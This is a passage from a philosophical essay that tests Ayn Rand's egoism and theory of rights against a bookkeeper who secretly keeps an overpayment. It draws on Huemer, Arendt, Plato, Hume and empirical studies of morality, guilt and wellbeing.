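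It is easy to see why Biddle's book is one of the books Mack criticizes. Biddle says that the consequences of recognizing reality "can only be positive", but someone reporting what happens to honest people would normally write "are usually positive". His wording suggests that he settled the matter before looking at any consequences.

Those who take flourishing as Rand's standard can avoid the Shuffle by openly choosing the conceptual version. They hold that honesty is part of happiness, so what the bookkeeper gains by theft only seems good. This view is consistent, and most of us would rather be Roark than a rich embezzler. But Badhwar and Long admit that it depends on a prior claim about consequences, because nobody would count justice as part of a good life if it regularly led to disease and death. The bookkeeper can accept that claim, because it is about what justice does for people in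 normal circumstances, and she is just in those circumstances.

### Benefiting from other people's honesty

In a debate with the law professor Ilya Somin, Will Thomas of the Atlas Society, an Objectivist organisation, argued that it is in your interest to respect other people's rights because it is in your interest to live in a society that respects rights. The economist Bryan Caplan, who was in the audience, called this a bald example of the fallacy of composition, the mistake of assuming that what is true of a whole must be true of each part. In a 2011 post on Econlib, he compared it to claiming that it is in your interest to stay seated at a concert because it is in your interest for concert-goers to stay seated. If everybody stands, nobody sees any better and everyone's legs hurt, but a person who stands while the rest stay seated gets the best view.

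Caplan is right about the argument. The bookkeeper benefits greatly from living among people who return overpayments, and she will still live among them if she keeps one. Caplan does accept what he calls the solid core of Thomas's position, that trade and production benefit nearly everyone. He thinks this shows that rational people have few major conflicts of interest, but not that they have none.

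Michael Young offered a better version of the appeal to society in *The Journal of Ayn Rand Studies* (2004). He argues that many of the things people most need from each other depend on mutual trust, and that they also need real recognition from others, which they can't get while secretly preying on them. For example, a bookkeeper who has been embezzling may well feel that colleagues who praise her honesty at her retirement party are praising someone else. Caplan's concert example doesn't answer this argument, because the loss Young describes falls on the predator himself.

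Young says that egoism may not support Rand's rule against ever sacrificing others for one's own benefit, but that it plausibly supports a narrower rule against gaining by harming others in ways that undermine mutual trust. The narrower rule clearly forbids the bookkeeper to rob her friends, but it is less clear that it protects a customer in another country who will never notice the missing money. Huemer, whose earlier article Young was criticising, replied in the same issue and continued to defend the view that an egoist should accept prudent predation.

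Caplan also points out that Hank Rearden, one of Rand's heroes in *Atlas Shrugged*, declines to argue from the good of society. Rearden says he could tell his accusers that looters always run out of victims, but he won't. He tells them instead that even if people really could achieve their good by sacrificing him, he would refuse and fight them. Caplan finds this far more compelling than Rand's official view that rational interests never conflict. But Rearden is speaking as the intended victim. The customer could make the same speech to the bookkeeper, which would explain why he should fight to get his money back, but an egoist would still have to explain why she shouldn't take it.

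### Great cruelty for a dime

Huemer's argument against ethical egoism allows for any hidden harm that wrongdoing does to the wrongdoer. If ethical egoism is true, then a person who could gain a net benefit equal to a dime, after counting such harms, by torturing and killing 500 people ought to do it. But he ought not to do it, so ethical egoism is false.

In Huemer's example, the killer is ten cents better off even after subtracting his guilt, the risk of punishment, the harm to his character and whatever else an Objectivist wants to include. The replies to the bookkeeper example all add ways she would be worse off, so they can't answer Huemer's example, which already subtracts any such harm.

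An Objectivist will probably object that the case is impossible, because no human being could do such a thing and benefit from it. That may be true of everyone who has ever lived, but Rand can hardly rule out imaginary cases when she relies so heavily on an indestructible robot. As with the gouty toes, this reply also makes the crime wrong because it harms the person who commits it, instead of because of what it does to the victims. The egoist could instead say that the killer should go ahead, but Huemer remarks that anyone can maintain any belief if he is willing to accept enough absurd consequences.

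Rand would have been as horrified by the killings as anyone. She held that every person is an end in himself and that nobody may sacrifice others to himself. In *Is Benevolent Egoism Coherent?* (2002), Huemer examines several of her arguments for this rule and finds that each relies either on implausible claims about what happens to people who break it or on assumptions that conflict with egoism. He suggests that she may not have been an egoist in the usual sense, since her positions fit this rule much better than they fit the principle that a person's only reasons come from his own interests. On that reading, her heroes would never make the bookkeeper's calculation, but the rule they live by would need a foundation other than their own good.

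## Can people who wrong others live with it?

If the bookkeeper keeps the customer's second payment and nobody finds out, she may still lose her good opinion of herself. Rand thought that this loss was ruinous and that nobody who lives by wronging others escapes it. In her Wisconsin lecture, she says that people who pursue irrational values such as destruction may think they are happy, but feel only "a moment's relief" from a "chronic state of terror". If she is right, wrongdoers can't live with what they have done even if nobody finds out, so it hardly matters how small the risk of discovery is.

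### Evasion and self-esteem

In the Ayn Rand Lexicon's *Self-Esteem*, Galt defines self-esteem as a person's firm conviction that he is able to think and deserves to be happy. A dog can do without this conviction because it eats without deciding to, but a human being has to will each act. Galt argues that even getting and eating food implies that the person deserves to live. Someone who believes himself incompetent or worthless therefore has trouble seeing why he should make the effort.

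According to Rand, people destroy their self-esteem by evasion, which she also calls blanking out. Evasion means refusing to look at something one could see, as when a factory manager leaves a safety report unopened because he suspects what is in it. This refusal distinguishes it from ignorance and honest error. In the Ayn Rand Lexicon's *Evasion*, Galt says the evader feels lasting fear because he has thrown away the faculty he survives by, and lasting guilt because he knows he did it on purpose.

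Galt says that permanent guilt comes from the blank-out by which a person tries to escape a crime, not from "any crime you have ever committed." This makes Rand more forgiving than her tone suggests, since someone who admits a wrong and puts it right can recover his self-respect. But it also leaves a gap in her argument. If the bookkeeper admits to herself that she is a thief, she hasn't obviously blanked anything out, so it is unclear why she should feel afraid or guilty.

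Rand could reply that people who can admit such a thing calmly are hollow. In the Ayn Rand Lexicon's *Amoralism*, she describes a man who can't judge himself by any standard and whose only thought is "I am good because it's me." She sees "a physical hulk driven by chronic anxiety" behind the "I." This doesn't sound much like the bookkeeper, who may be proud of her skill, her languages and how she raised her son, and who gives little weight to one theft. And somebody would have to study amoralists to learn whether even they are anxious.

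Smith's *Egoism without Permission* (2024) is the most recent full account of the psychology. She writes about people who accept Rand's egoism but practise it badly because of beliefs and habits they barely notice. She discusses how they regard their desires, whether they trust their judgment, whether they have self-esteem, and whether they think they need a higher authority's permission to be happy. These affect one another. For example, someone who feels inadequate may avoid risks worth taking, or take offence so easily that he drives away the people he wants as friends. This is believable, and readers don't have to be egoists to agree with it.

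Smith holds that nobody has to earn "his place at the table of life", and that morality has authority over a person only because he wants to be happy. This is compatible with her claim, in the blog post *Tara Smith's "Egoism without Permission"* (2024), that a person needs "well-earned self-esteem". A woman needs nobody's permission to take up the violin, but she still has to earn the belief that she plays it well.

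Together, though, they make guilt hard to interpret. Smith thinks nearly everyone grows up equating goodness with altruism, and that people who reject an idea may still hold it subconsciously. So when the bookkeeper feels bad about the money, she has to decide whether the feeling is a warning or a leftover from her upbringing. The feeling itself can't settle this, because on Rand's theory emotions only reflect value judgments a person has already made, including mistaken ones. She has to work out whether the theft was bad for her without relying on her guilt, even though the guilt was supposed to be part of what made it bad.

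Smith says she is not a trained psychologist and that she relies on familiar features of people's experience. Relying on such experience is a reasonable way to describe self-doubt in people who have it, but it can't show that everyone who cheats feels self-doubt.

### Arendt on living with a murderer

Hannah Arendt, a political philosopher who fled Nazi Germany, reported in 1961 on the trial of Adolf Eichmann, who had organised the deportation of Jews to the death camps. In her 1964 essay *Personal Responsibility Under Dictatorship*, she asks what was different about the few Germans who refused to take any part in public life under Hitler.

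According to Arendt, the people who refused to take part asked themselves whether they could still live in peace with themselves after doing certain things. She doesn't think they held more firmly to moral rules. The respectable people who had always done so were the first to give in, she says, and they exchanged one set of values for another as easily as people might change their table manners. When the regime tried to force the refusers to take part, they chose to die. They refused to murder, in her words, because "they were unwilling to live together with a murderer—themselves."

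For these people, the two senses of "live with" required opposite choices, and they gave up their lives to keep their self-respect. On a survivalist reading of Rand, it would be hard to explain why they were right.

In *Some Questions of Moral Philosophy*, a set of later lectures, Arendt traces the test back to Socrates, who says in Plato's *Gorgias* that he would rather have most people disagree with him than be out of tune with himself. She describes thinking as a silent conversation in which one person takes both parts. A man can walk away from a friend who has done something vile, but if he did it himself, he has to share all his later thoughts with the person who did it. So no crime is completely hidden, because the person who committed it has always witnessed it.

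Arendt and Rand both find the root of evil in a refusal to think rather than in wicked desires. Rand believes that the person who refuses lives in constant fear and guilt. Arendt believes that he may feel nothing, since she sees a bad conscience as a sign that someone is still thinking. She says that a criminal's safest course is to forget what he did, and that the greatest evildoers "are those who don't remember" because they never gave the matter any thought.

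So Arendt did not expect her test to restrain everyone. It works only for people who habitually examine themselves, and she stresses that education does not supply this habit. Some of the murderers of the Third Reich were good family men who read Hölderlin and listened to Bach. A conscience also does not always object to the right things. According to Arendt, Eichmann's conscience rebelled at the idea of cruelty but not at the idea of murder.

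Arendt also calls her results "negative". The test may stop a civil servant from signing deportation orders, but it doesn't require him to hide a family in his attic, since he may be able to live with himself after doing nothing. She defends those who refused to take part against the charge of irresponsibility by saying that they were powerless to do more, and that no dictatorship could last if enough people withdrew their support. This is a good defence, but its second half relies on the effects on the regime rather than on anyone's peace of mind.

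### The ring of Gyges and the sensible knave

Philosophers have long doubted that conscience is enough without the fear of being caught. In Plato's *Republic*, Glaucon tells Socrates the legend of the ring of Gyges. A shepherd finds a ring that makes him invisible, and uses it to seduce the queen, kill the king and take the throne. Glaucon suggests that a just man with such a ring would soon do the same.

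Arendt's version of Socrates can answer that the shepherd is still visible to himself, which would stop a shepherd who minds what he sees. Plato himself answers that injustice is a disorder of the soul, and he describes a tyrant who is a slave to his appetites and terrified of everyone around him. Rand's looters are much like this tyrant, but the shepherd could want only one kingdom, take it, and rule it calmly for thirty years.

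Arendt notices that Glaucon himself believes justice is better than injustice, although Socrates' arguments haven't convinced him. She thinks his own nature has convinced him. If so, Socrates can explain why some people can't live with injustice, but he has no argument to offer people with a different nature.

Hume discusses a more ordinary case in his *Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751). His "sensible knave" agrees that honesty is a good general rule, follows it most of the time, and profits from the exceptions, as the bookkeeper does. Hume replies that honest people value "inward peace of mind" and the satisfaction of looking back on their own conduct, and that the knave gives these up for "worthless toys and gewgaws". But he admits that it would be hard to find an argument that satisfies a man whose heart doesn't rebel against the knave's policy.

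Hume could admit this without undermining his theory, because he based morality on feelings that most people share and didn't expect an argument to produce them in people who lack them. Admitting it is harder for Rand, because she wanted to show that honesty is in the interest of anyone who chooses to live, including a contented knave.

### Are good people happier?

Whether people who wrong others are contented is at least partly a question of fact. Some of the best research on it is in *Are moral people happier?* (Sun, Wu and Goodwin, 2025), which used other people's judgments of each participant's morality. Friends, relatives and partners rated two samples of American undergraduates, with 221 and 286 students. In China, 711 employees rated their coworkers. In a third group, Americans nominated the most moral, least moral and morally average people they knew, and 281 of these nominees reported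 on their own well-being.

People with better moral reputations were generally happier and found more meaning in their lives. The pattern was about the same for kindness and integrity, and it generally held when the researchers controlled for religiosity and how much the raters liked the person. In Psyche's *Are morally good people any happier or sadder than others*, Sun adds that the link with happiness appeared in only one of the two student samples.

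These results count against the idea that people usually sacrifice their happiness by being good, but they don't show that goodness makes people happy. Sun points out that miserable people may behave worse because they are too preoccupied with their own distress to care much about others. She also suggests that moral people may be happier because others like and respect them. In that case, someone who wrongs others but keeps a good reputation would enjoy the same benefit. Her suggestion that honest people are less burdened by having things to hide is closer to Rand's view, but she has yet to test it.

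The design also can't detect a successful secret wrongdoer. The bookkeeper's friends would rate her as honest because, as far as they know, she is. If she is also happy, her happiness would count as evidence that moral people are happier.

Other researchers have relied on what people say about themselves. *Prospective associations between strengths of moral character and health* followed 1,209 employees of a large American services company and combined their survey answers with medical insurance claims. Those who reported living by high moral standards had 21 to 51 percent lower odds of depression. The researchers measured character before health, so depression is less likely to explain the answers about character. But people who say they have high standards may not live by them. *Being good to look good* found that people who report a strong moral character sometimes judge others more harshly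 than themselves, in ways that serve their reputations.

It is also unclear which moral code this evidence supports. Sun and her colleagues counted compassion as part of moral character, and so did *Is Virtue Good for You?*, which studied compassion, patience and self-control in 1,218 people, using 43,164 observations. The researchers chose these virtues because they aren't obviously enjoyable. The situations that called for them tended to be unpleasant, but exercising them seemed to help people cope. None of the three is on Rand's list of virtues. If virtue does make people happier, ordinary kindness may contribute as much as anything specific to Objectivism.

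### Do wrongdoers die young?

Rand offered "any criminal or any dictatorship" as evidence that people who live by force or fraud destroy themselves. Criminals do tend to die early. In *Delinquency and Mortality* (2000), the criminologist John Laub and the psychiatrist George Vaillant followed 475 delinquent boys from Boston and 456 other boys from similarly poor neighbourhoods there to the age of 65. Thirteen percent of the delinquents died of unnatural causes, such as accidents and killings, compared with 6 percent of the others.

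Both groups grew up poor, so poverty alone is unlikely to explain the difference between them, although it may explain much of the gap between offenders and the general public. Addiction is another likely cause. *Substance Use Disorders, Psychiatric Disorders, and Mortality after Release from Prison* (Chang et al., 2015) studied 47,326 people who had left Swedish prisons and estimated that alcohol and drug disorders could account for about a third of the men's deaths and half of the women's.

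Rand might say that addiction is one way people try to escape reality, so subtracting these deaths would hide part of the harm she is talking about. That is a fair point about a man who drinks to forget what he has done, but less so about one who was already an addict and stole to pay for heroin. The Swedish study also covers only people convicted in court, and the Boston delinquents had come to the attention of the authorities too, so neither group provides much evidence about an embezzler who avoids getting caught and has a secure income and good medical care.

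Kings had more power to wrong others than almost anyone, and historians know what killed many of them. *Killing Kings* (Eisner, 2011) covers 1,513 monarchs in 45 European monarchies between 600 and 1800. About 22 percent died violently, including about 15 percent who were murdered. That is roughly one murder for every hundred years of rule. At that rate, a king who reigned for twenty years had about an 18 percent chance of being murdered.

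Eisner also found that a monarch was in greater danger if either of his last two predecessors had been murdered. He connects these runs of murders with civil wars and feuds, which endangered good kings as well as bad ones. Although the pattern resembles Rand's picture of a brute waiting for another brute to crush his skull, Eisner didn't compare just kings with unjust ones. The University of Cambridge's article on the study, *Enrique of Transtamare kills his half-brother Pedro I*, mentions the young Edward V and his brother, who were probably murdered in the Tower of London before they had wronged anybody.

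The article's title refers to a quarrel between two murderers, Pedro and Enrique, who fared differently. In 1362 Pedro invited the Sultan of Granada to peace talks and had him killed. Seven years later Enrique killed Pedro and took his throne. Enrique reigned for ten years and left the crown to his son.

Early deaths are also weak evidence of a guilty conscience. A thief can die crashing a stolen car, and a king can be stabbed by his brother, without either ever having felt guilty. To support Rand's claim about self-esteem, researchers would have to find harm that comes from the wrongdoer's own mind.

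### Too little guilt and too much

Psychopaths are the clearest challenge to that claim. In *The Mask of Sanity* (1941), the psychiatrist Hervey Cleckley described patients who were charming and unreliable, and listed an absence of nervousness and a lack of remorse among their typical features. They are nearly the opposite of Rand's anxious amoralist. Robert Hare's checklist, the one psychologists now use most, also includes lack of remorse. Psychopaths therefore feel little guilt partly by definition, but the existence of such people is still a discovery.

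Psychopaths seem to be rare outside prisons. Jeremy Coid and colleagues (2009), in *Prevalence and Correlates of Psychopathic Traits in the Household Population of Great Britain*, assessed 638 adults and estimated the prevalence of psychopathy at about 0.6 percent. Their results give Rand some support, because higher psychopathy scores were associated with more suicide attempts, drug dependence, homelessness, imprisonment and panic disorder, and few people would want such a life. But guilt probably doesn't explain these problems, and because the results are averages, some psychopaths could still do well.

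Most wrongdoers are not psychopaths, and many ordinary people do suffer after harming others. *The Impact of Reported Direct and Indirect Killing on Mental Health Symptoms in Iraq War Veterans* (Maguen et al., 2010) covers 2,797 American soldiers who had returned from Iraq. Forty percent said they had killed someone or been responsible for a killing. These soldiers had more symptoms of post-traumatic stress and more trouble with alcohol, anger and relationships than the others, even after allowing for how much combat they had seen.

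This is the best evidence here that killing is hard to live with. But the law permits soldiers to fire on armed attackers, and Rand allowed killing in self-defence, so if these soldiers suffer, their distress does not show that they acted wrongly. An Objectivist can call it unearned guilt, like Rearden's, and hope that a therapist will relieve it. But a therapist could presumably relieve an embezzler's guilt too, so the Objectivist needs some reason other than the guilt itself to say that treating the soldier would be kind and treating the embezzler would be a mistake.

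### When people differ in what they can bear

For many people conscience is a strong reason to behave well, sometimes stronger than the fear of death. But if morality were founded on conscience, different people would have different obligations. A scrupulous man who lies awake after telling a small lie would have done something terrible, while a hardened swindler would have done nothing wrong. Practice could even make more things permissible for the swindler, since his tenth fraud probably troubles him less than his first.

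A defender could appeal to what people could live with if they thought honestly about what they had done. This would be an improvement, and it is close to what both Rand and Arendt had in mind. The defender could then condemn the manager with the unopened report and many of the officials who preferred not to ask where the trains were going. But some people can think honestly about what they have done and not mind. If the bookkeeper is one of them, a critic can say only that she *ought* to mind, which requires a standard that doesn't depend on her conscience.

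Rand agreed that people need such a standard. Galt says that a person cannot choose whether he needs self-esteem, and that "his only choice is the standard by which to gauge it." The customer has the simplest reason to look for a standard firmer than the bookkeeper's conscience, because he paid the same invoice twice and she owes him $10,000 even if she feels no guilt.

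## Why does Objectivism forbid imposing values on others?

The customer would say he has a right to his $10,000, and Rand would agree, whatever the bookkeeper feels. In her essay "Man's Rights" (1963), she defines a right as a principle that marks out and approves a person's "freedom of action in a social context". She thinks there is only one basic right, the right to one's own life. Since living means acting to sustain oneself, this is a right to take actions such as thinking, working, trading and keeping what one earns. Other people's only obligation is not to interfere.

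Rand used this definition against the Democratic Party's 1960 platform, which promised Americans rights to a job, a decent home, medical care and a good education. She asked of each item, "At whose expense?" If a sick man has a right to treatment, someone must provide or pay for it, willingly or not, and she compared this to a right to enslave. In her view, the sick man may buy treatment from any doctor willing to sell it. Likewise, the right to free speech lets a speaker hire a lecture hall but doesn't oblige anyone to lend him one.

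According to Rand, people can violate rights only by physical force, and her basic political principle is that nobody may be the first to use it. Victims may use force in return, usually through the police and courts. The ban applies to governments too, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists conscription, compulsory redistribution and laws that force people to become healthier, wealthier or more virtuous among the things it rules out.

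Objectivism forbids less than the phrase "imposing values" might suggest. A father who stops speaking to his son over the son's choice of spouse is pressing his values on him and may cause him great pain, but he uses no force and violates no right. Rand even denied that a private newspaper censors a writer when it refuses to print him.

People who give up force can still persuade each other and trade. In her Wisconsin lecture, Rand calls the principle of trade the only rational ethical principle for all human relationships. Each trader decides for himself whether an exchange is worth making. She applies the principle even to love, which she calls a spiritual payment for the pleasure one person takes in another's virtues. The encyclopedia points out that parents give small children far more than they receive, and that it is unclear what payment a severely disabled spouse could make. The principle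 also doesn't explain why someone who could simply take a thing should trade for it. Rand gives several reasons not to take it, and they don't all protect the same people.

### What counts as force

Rand counts fraud and breach of contract as indirect force, because the wrongdoer gets something without its owner's consent. A bookkeeper who fraudulently moves money between accounts uses force in this sense, though less obviously than a robber with a gun.

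In *Debate*, an exchange of essays with Rand's defender Stephen Hicks, her libertarian critic Matt Zwolinski imagines a thief who gets into an unlocked car and drives away. The thief never touches the owner, so calling this "force" seems to mean only that he violated the owner's right to the car. If so, Rand can't explain why violating rights is wrong by saying that it involves force.

*From Defiant Egoist to Submissive Citizen* (Long, 2020) reports an answer by Gregory Salmieri. A chipmunk's store of nuts feeds it through the winter as a bear's fat feeds the bear, and is just as much a part of its life. A person's car is likewise a part of him outside his body, so stealing it is like breaking his legs. This bases the ban on theft on facts about how people live, although the analogy is weaker for property the owner hardly needs, such as a billionaire's twentieth car.

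Darryl Wright stretches the idea of force much further. Rand wanted citizens to pay for their government voluntarily. Wright argues that if no voluntary system worked, a citizen who refused to pay what she could afford would be initiating force, because her refusal would threaten everyone's rights. Long calls this "dangerously Orwellian" and asks why it wouldn't also apply to people who decline to pay for schools or bridges. He is right to worry, because if doing nothing can count as force, the rule against force no longer protects people who want to be left alone.

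Wright and Onkar Ghate, another Objectivist philosopher, also separate the ban on force from rights. They hold that the ban applies everywhere, while rights are principles for designing a legal system and exist only in an organised society. Long doubts this distinction, because if only force violates rights, respecting rights and not initiating force require the same conduct. The distinction would matter to someone living among thieves. If her only reason to respect rights is that she benefits when people generally respect them, she has no such reason where nobody respects hers.

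### Benefits that a person doesn't want

Rand's most distinctive argument against force, in her 1965 essay *What Is Capitalism?*, relies on her description of the good as a mind's evaluation of the facts. Force makes a person act against his own evaluation, so whatever he gets that way "is not a value to anyone". She compares providing the good by force to giving a man a picture gallery and cutting out his eyes.

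Rand also blames the rival theories of the good for dictatorship. She argues that people who think the good is intrinsic will force others to do it, while people who think it is subjective can settle disagreements only by force. This is unfair to both. Someone who thinks the good is intrinsic can believe that free choice is good in itself, and someone who thinks values are subjective may see no reason why his own should prevail.

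To examine the argument about unwanted benefits more closely, suppose a man with a spreading infection refuses penicillin because he believes a herbal tea will cure him. Two nurses hold him down while a doctor injects him, and he recovers and lives another forty years.

Rand's comparison to a blinded man doesn't fit this patient, because he can enjoy his recovery as much as anyone, even though the penicillin killed the bacteria without his approval. Her theory also makes it hard to deny that the injection was good for him, since it holds that the facts about his life, not his wishes, settle what is good for him.

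In the same essay, Rand calls the kind of value the doctor could appeal to "philosophically objective", meaning a thing's value as judged by the most rational mind with the greatest knowledge available at the time. By this test an aeroplane is worth more than a bicycle, however many people prefer bicycles. Rand adds that a man who never travels beyond the range of a bicycle has no reason to pay for an aeroplane. That qualification does not apply to the patient, who needs penicillin as much as any other infected person.

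If nature sets what is good for the patient, why must he choose it? The best Objectivist answer is that nature also sets how a human being has to live, which is by forming judgments and acting on them. Penicillin is good for the patient because it serves that kind of life, and people who take over his decisions damage that life. In his essay for Cato Unbound, Long attributes a similar thought to Rand. He says she held that self-direction is an essential part of the good life, so a way of life that others force on a person is no longer the best one for him. An Objectivist can add that the doctor understands the infection but knows little about the rest of the patient's life. Rand says that values can't exist apart from a person's needs, goals and knowledge, and a doctor who forced the botanist to take her drug might condemn her to forty years of misery.

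This answer is convincing about careers, marriages and religions. Parents who force their daughter to become a surgeon can't also give her the experience of finding her own work. But forcing a single injection on the patient interrupts his self-direction for ten minutes and gives him forty more years of it. If he later admits that the tea was useless and thanks the nurses, he has grasped the value of the penicillin with his own mind, as Rand requires, though only after the injection.

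An Objectivist could instead defend consent as a general rule. If doctors could overrule patients whenever they felt confident, anyone could be overruled by a doctor who was confident but wrong. That is a good reason to require consent, but its strength depends on how often doctors make mistakes, and it doesn't show that this patient gained nothing.

The argument applies only to people who use force for their victim's own good. It doesn't cover a mugger, who doesn't claim to be giving his victim a value. Nor does it cover a government that taxes one man to buy penicillin for another, since the recipient may be delighted to have it.

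### What force does to the victim and the user

Rand's broader argument starts from her claim that people survive by reasoning. Reasoning helps them only if they can act on their conclusions. A farmer who has worked out the best time to plant gains nothing from knowing this if an official with a gun makes him plant a month earlier. Force therefore undermines its victims' means of survival. The argument applies to the taxpayer and the mugger's victim as well as the patient, since someone else has overridden each person's plans.

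Rand goes further and says that "a rational mind does not work under compulsion", with Galileo as her example. She is right that "a gun is not an argument". The Inquisition could make Galileo recant, but its threats gave him no reason to believe that the earth stands still. But his mind went on working, and he wrote his book on mechanics, *Two New Sciences*, under house arrest. The aircraft designer Andrei Tupolev led the design of a successful Soviet bomber while a prisoner of the secret police. Compulsion often makes people think less well, or hide what they think, but it doesn't usually stop them from thinking.

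Wright holds that force, or the threat of it, paralyses the victim's thinking in a way that most natural obstacles don't, because it keeps him from concentrating on his long-term goals. Against this, Long argues that a person frantically trying to pay her rent is just as distracted as one frantically trying to pay her taxes. Rand would count only taxation as force, so distraction can't be what distinguishes force from other obstacles.

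Long also notices that all this concerns the victim, whereas an egoist will want to know what force does to the person who uses it. Wright's work contains a partial answer. He argues that when rulers impose a doctrine, even Newton's physics, it becomes whatever they say it is, and they no longer have to justify themselves to anyone. Rulers who silence their critics are therefore likely to make worse decisions, some of which will hurt the rulers too. But this gives the bookkeeper no reason to return the money, because she isn't silencing anyone.

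Rand speaks more directly to the aggressor when she says that people who live by force depend on their victims, who could live without them. Dependence alone can't be what makes looting wrong, though, since a barber in a modern economy also depends on farmers for every meal. Rand would say that the farmers deal with the barber willingly, while a looter depends on people who have every reason to resist him, deceive him or leave, as the producers do in *Atlas Shrugged*, where the economy then collapses.

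Together with the claim that force disables reason, this makes a fairly strong case against enslaving a whole population, because the rulers would be damaging the minds they depend on. But Rand weakens this case in *What Is Capitalism?* by conceding that the rulers, who were the ones using force, escaped the misery. She says that the entire population of Soviet Russia had lived in misery for over two generations, "with the exception of a minuscule clique of rulers".

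### Ends in themselves

Rand condemns the aggressor directly only in her remaining argument. There she bases her rule against sacrificing others to oneself on the claim that every human being, like life itself, is an end and not a means to the welfare of others.

In his critique of Rand's lecture, Huemer asks for whom each person is supposed to be an end. If Smith's life is an end in itself only for Smith, it could have value to Jones only as a means, and Rand has given Jones no reason not to sacrifice Smith when Jones would benefit. If Smith's life is an end in itself for everyone, then Rand is wrong that value is always relative to a particular person. Jones would also seem to have a reason to promote Smith's life for its own sake, which egoism denies.

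In *Ayn Rand's Theory of Rights* (Bleeding Heart Libertarians, 2014), Zwolinski finds the same gap in a passage from Galt's speech that Rand quotes in "Man's Rights". Galt says it is right for a man to use his mind, act on his own judgment and keep the product of his work, and concludes that "he has a right to live as a rational being". But these premises concern only the man's own conduct, so they don't establish a right, which is a claim on the conduct of others. Zwolinski accepts that the value of your life to you gives you a reason to preserve it, but says it is less clear how it gives you a claim against anybody else. On an egoist theory, other people's obligation to leave you alone would have to come from their own interests, and Zwolinski doubts that it is always in someone's interest to return a lost wallet or tell the truth on a résumé.

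Hicks replies that human beings live by principles, and that a rational person can see that others need freedom for the same reasons she does. He also objects that talk of permissions and obligations is foreign to Rand's ethics, although Rand says that a man's rights impose an obligation "of a negative kind" on his neighbours.

Hicks's point about principles shows that if the bookkeeper is right to protect her own money, the customer is right to protect his, but it doesn't follow that she should leave his money alone. A chess player takes her opponent's queen even though she knows he has the same reason to want hers. Hicks adds that everyone is better off if people respect certain principles. That is true in general, but he leaves open the case of the selective predator, which is the one at issue.

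Eric Mack thinks that Rand's theory of rights has two strands. In one, respecting rights is a means to one's own survival or well-being. In the other, rights limit what people may do, whether or not respecting those rights benefits them. Mack calls these limits "deontic restraints", which he explains in *Moral Individualism* as restraints based on the wrongful character of certain actions and not merely on their bad results. The instrumental strand has a problem, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, because in quite realistic situations a person's survival can require him to violate someone else's right to life or property.

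Mack (2004), in *Honoring Ayn Rand*, illustrates the difference with Wesley Mouch, a government planner in *Atlas Shrugged*, who tries to enslave Hank Rearden. On the instrumental view, Wesley should leave Hank alone only because enslaving him would be bad for Wesley, so when Hank asserts his rights, he is advising Wesley about Wesley's interests. Mack thinks, surely correctly, that this misses the point of Hank's protest.

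Mack himself proposes that egoism and rights are equal parts of the idea that each person is an end in himself. Because Wesley has an ultimate end of his own, he has reason to pursue that end and not Hank's. Because Hank has one too, he isn't an object at Wesley's disposal, so Wesley has a reason not to use Hank, though no reason to serve him.

This answers half of Huemer's dilemma well. If everyone has to treat Smith as an end in himself, it doesn't follow that everyone has to promote Smith's life, since Jones can treat him as an end by leaving him alone. But Mack still has to explain why having an end of one's own requires others to treat one as an end. On Rand's theory, a deer's life is the deer's ultimate end, and a hunter can know this and shoot it anyway. Mack could say that Hank, unlike the deer, chooses his ends by reasoning and can demand to know why he should serve Wesley's. Many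 people would find that persuasive, and it resembles Kant's rule against treating people merely as means. But Wesley then has a reason to leave Hank alone that doesn't come from Wesley's own good, which makes egoism false if egoism means that a person's own good is his only ultimate reason for acting.

### Is using force bad for the person who uses it?

Those who take flourishing as Rand's standard of value hope to keep both her egoism and her ban on imposing values on others. If respecting other people is part of living well, then Wesley harms himself by enslaving Hank, even if he gets everything he wants.

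Long offers the most careful version. He agrees that Rand's argument from life and death supports only the goal of staying alive, and tries to get from there to a life of virtue. He says a life can be more or less human, just as objects can be larger or smaller. Reason explains more about human beings than any other capacity does, so a more rational life is a more human one. A person who deals with others by persuasion lives more rationally than one who uses violence, even if the violent person plans his crimes cleverly. The aggressor therefore chooses a life that is worse by his own standard.

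Salmieri thinks Rand doesn't need this solution, because virtue both sustains a human life and is part of it, like photosynthesis in a plant. Long replies that a plant dies if it stops photosynthesising, but a person who starts using force doesn't die.

Long's view explains why someone who admires reason would despise living as a bandit, but it may not rule out every act of force. If being human is a matter of degree, a small theft might make the thief's life only slightly less human, and the thief could spend the money on an education that makes up for the loss. Long could answer that nobody can regain rationality this way, but he would then need more than the idea of degrees to explain why not.

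In their encyclopedia entry, Badhwar and Long accept a flourishing-based reading of Rand and think it makes her egoism compatible with rights. Yet they admit that their objection about the gouty toes applies here too. It is good for Wesley to recognise that Hank is an end in himself, so Hank's status as an end has to come before the benefit to Wesley. This seems right to me, so the flourishing view can explain why a good person is glad to respect rights only after something else has explained why people have them.

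### The freedom to live badly

Rand defines the right to life as the freedom to take the actions "required by the nature of a rational being" to support, fulfil and enjoy his life. Galt adds that "nature forbids him the irrational". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Mack and Zwolinski object that this seems to give people only a right to live well. If we have rights because we need them to survive and be happy, we apparently have no right to follow a guru blindly, waste our property or commit suicide. A state that forced people to live rationally could then claim that it violated nobody's rights.

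Rand didn't want that conclusion. In her "Textbook of Americanism", excerpted in the Ayn Rand Institute's *Individual Rights*, she says that the collective can't prescribe a man's "choice of happiness". She also says that a person can exercise a right without anyone's permission.

Badhwar answers the objection by distinguishing why people have rights from what those rights allow them to do, as do Fred Miller and Adam Mossoff in a joint paper. If human beings had no use for freedom or property, and didn't care whether they lived or died, they would have no rights. But it doesn't follow that every exercise of a right must serve the need that explains it. Similarly, a town may build a library because its people need knowledge and still let them borrow books that teach them nothing.

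This is a good reply, and Rand's view of reason strengthens it. In *What Is Capitalism?*, she says that because people are neither omniscient nor infallible, they must be free to agree or disagree. Someone who may act only on correct judgments isn't free to use his judgment, because somebody else has to decide which judgments are correct. This argument protects the patient with the herbal tea better than the claim that penicillin was no value to him, because it gives him a right to refuse the drug even though it would save his life.

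This argument works less well for a man who has stopped using his judgment and is drinking himself to death. Nobody can force him to think, but his sister can hide the whisky. The Objectivist has to say that the man needs a general freedom to run his own life, and that his sister has no authority to suspend that freedom when he runs his life badly. I find that plausible, at least for an adult who understands what he is doing, but it is no longer an argument that the freedom to drink serves his life.

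It also makes the aggressor's question harder to answer. Suppose the customer who paid twice is this man, and he would spend the $10,000 on whisky. If survival is the standard, the bookkeeper does them both good by keeping it. Rand would still say the money is his, and her account of why people need rights explains why a court should order its return without asking how he will spend it. But if the case will never reach a court, the bookkeeper needs her own reason to send the money back. The obvious reason is that his life isn't hers to manage, but that reason concerns him rather than her own good.

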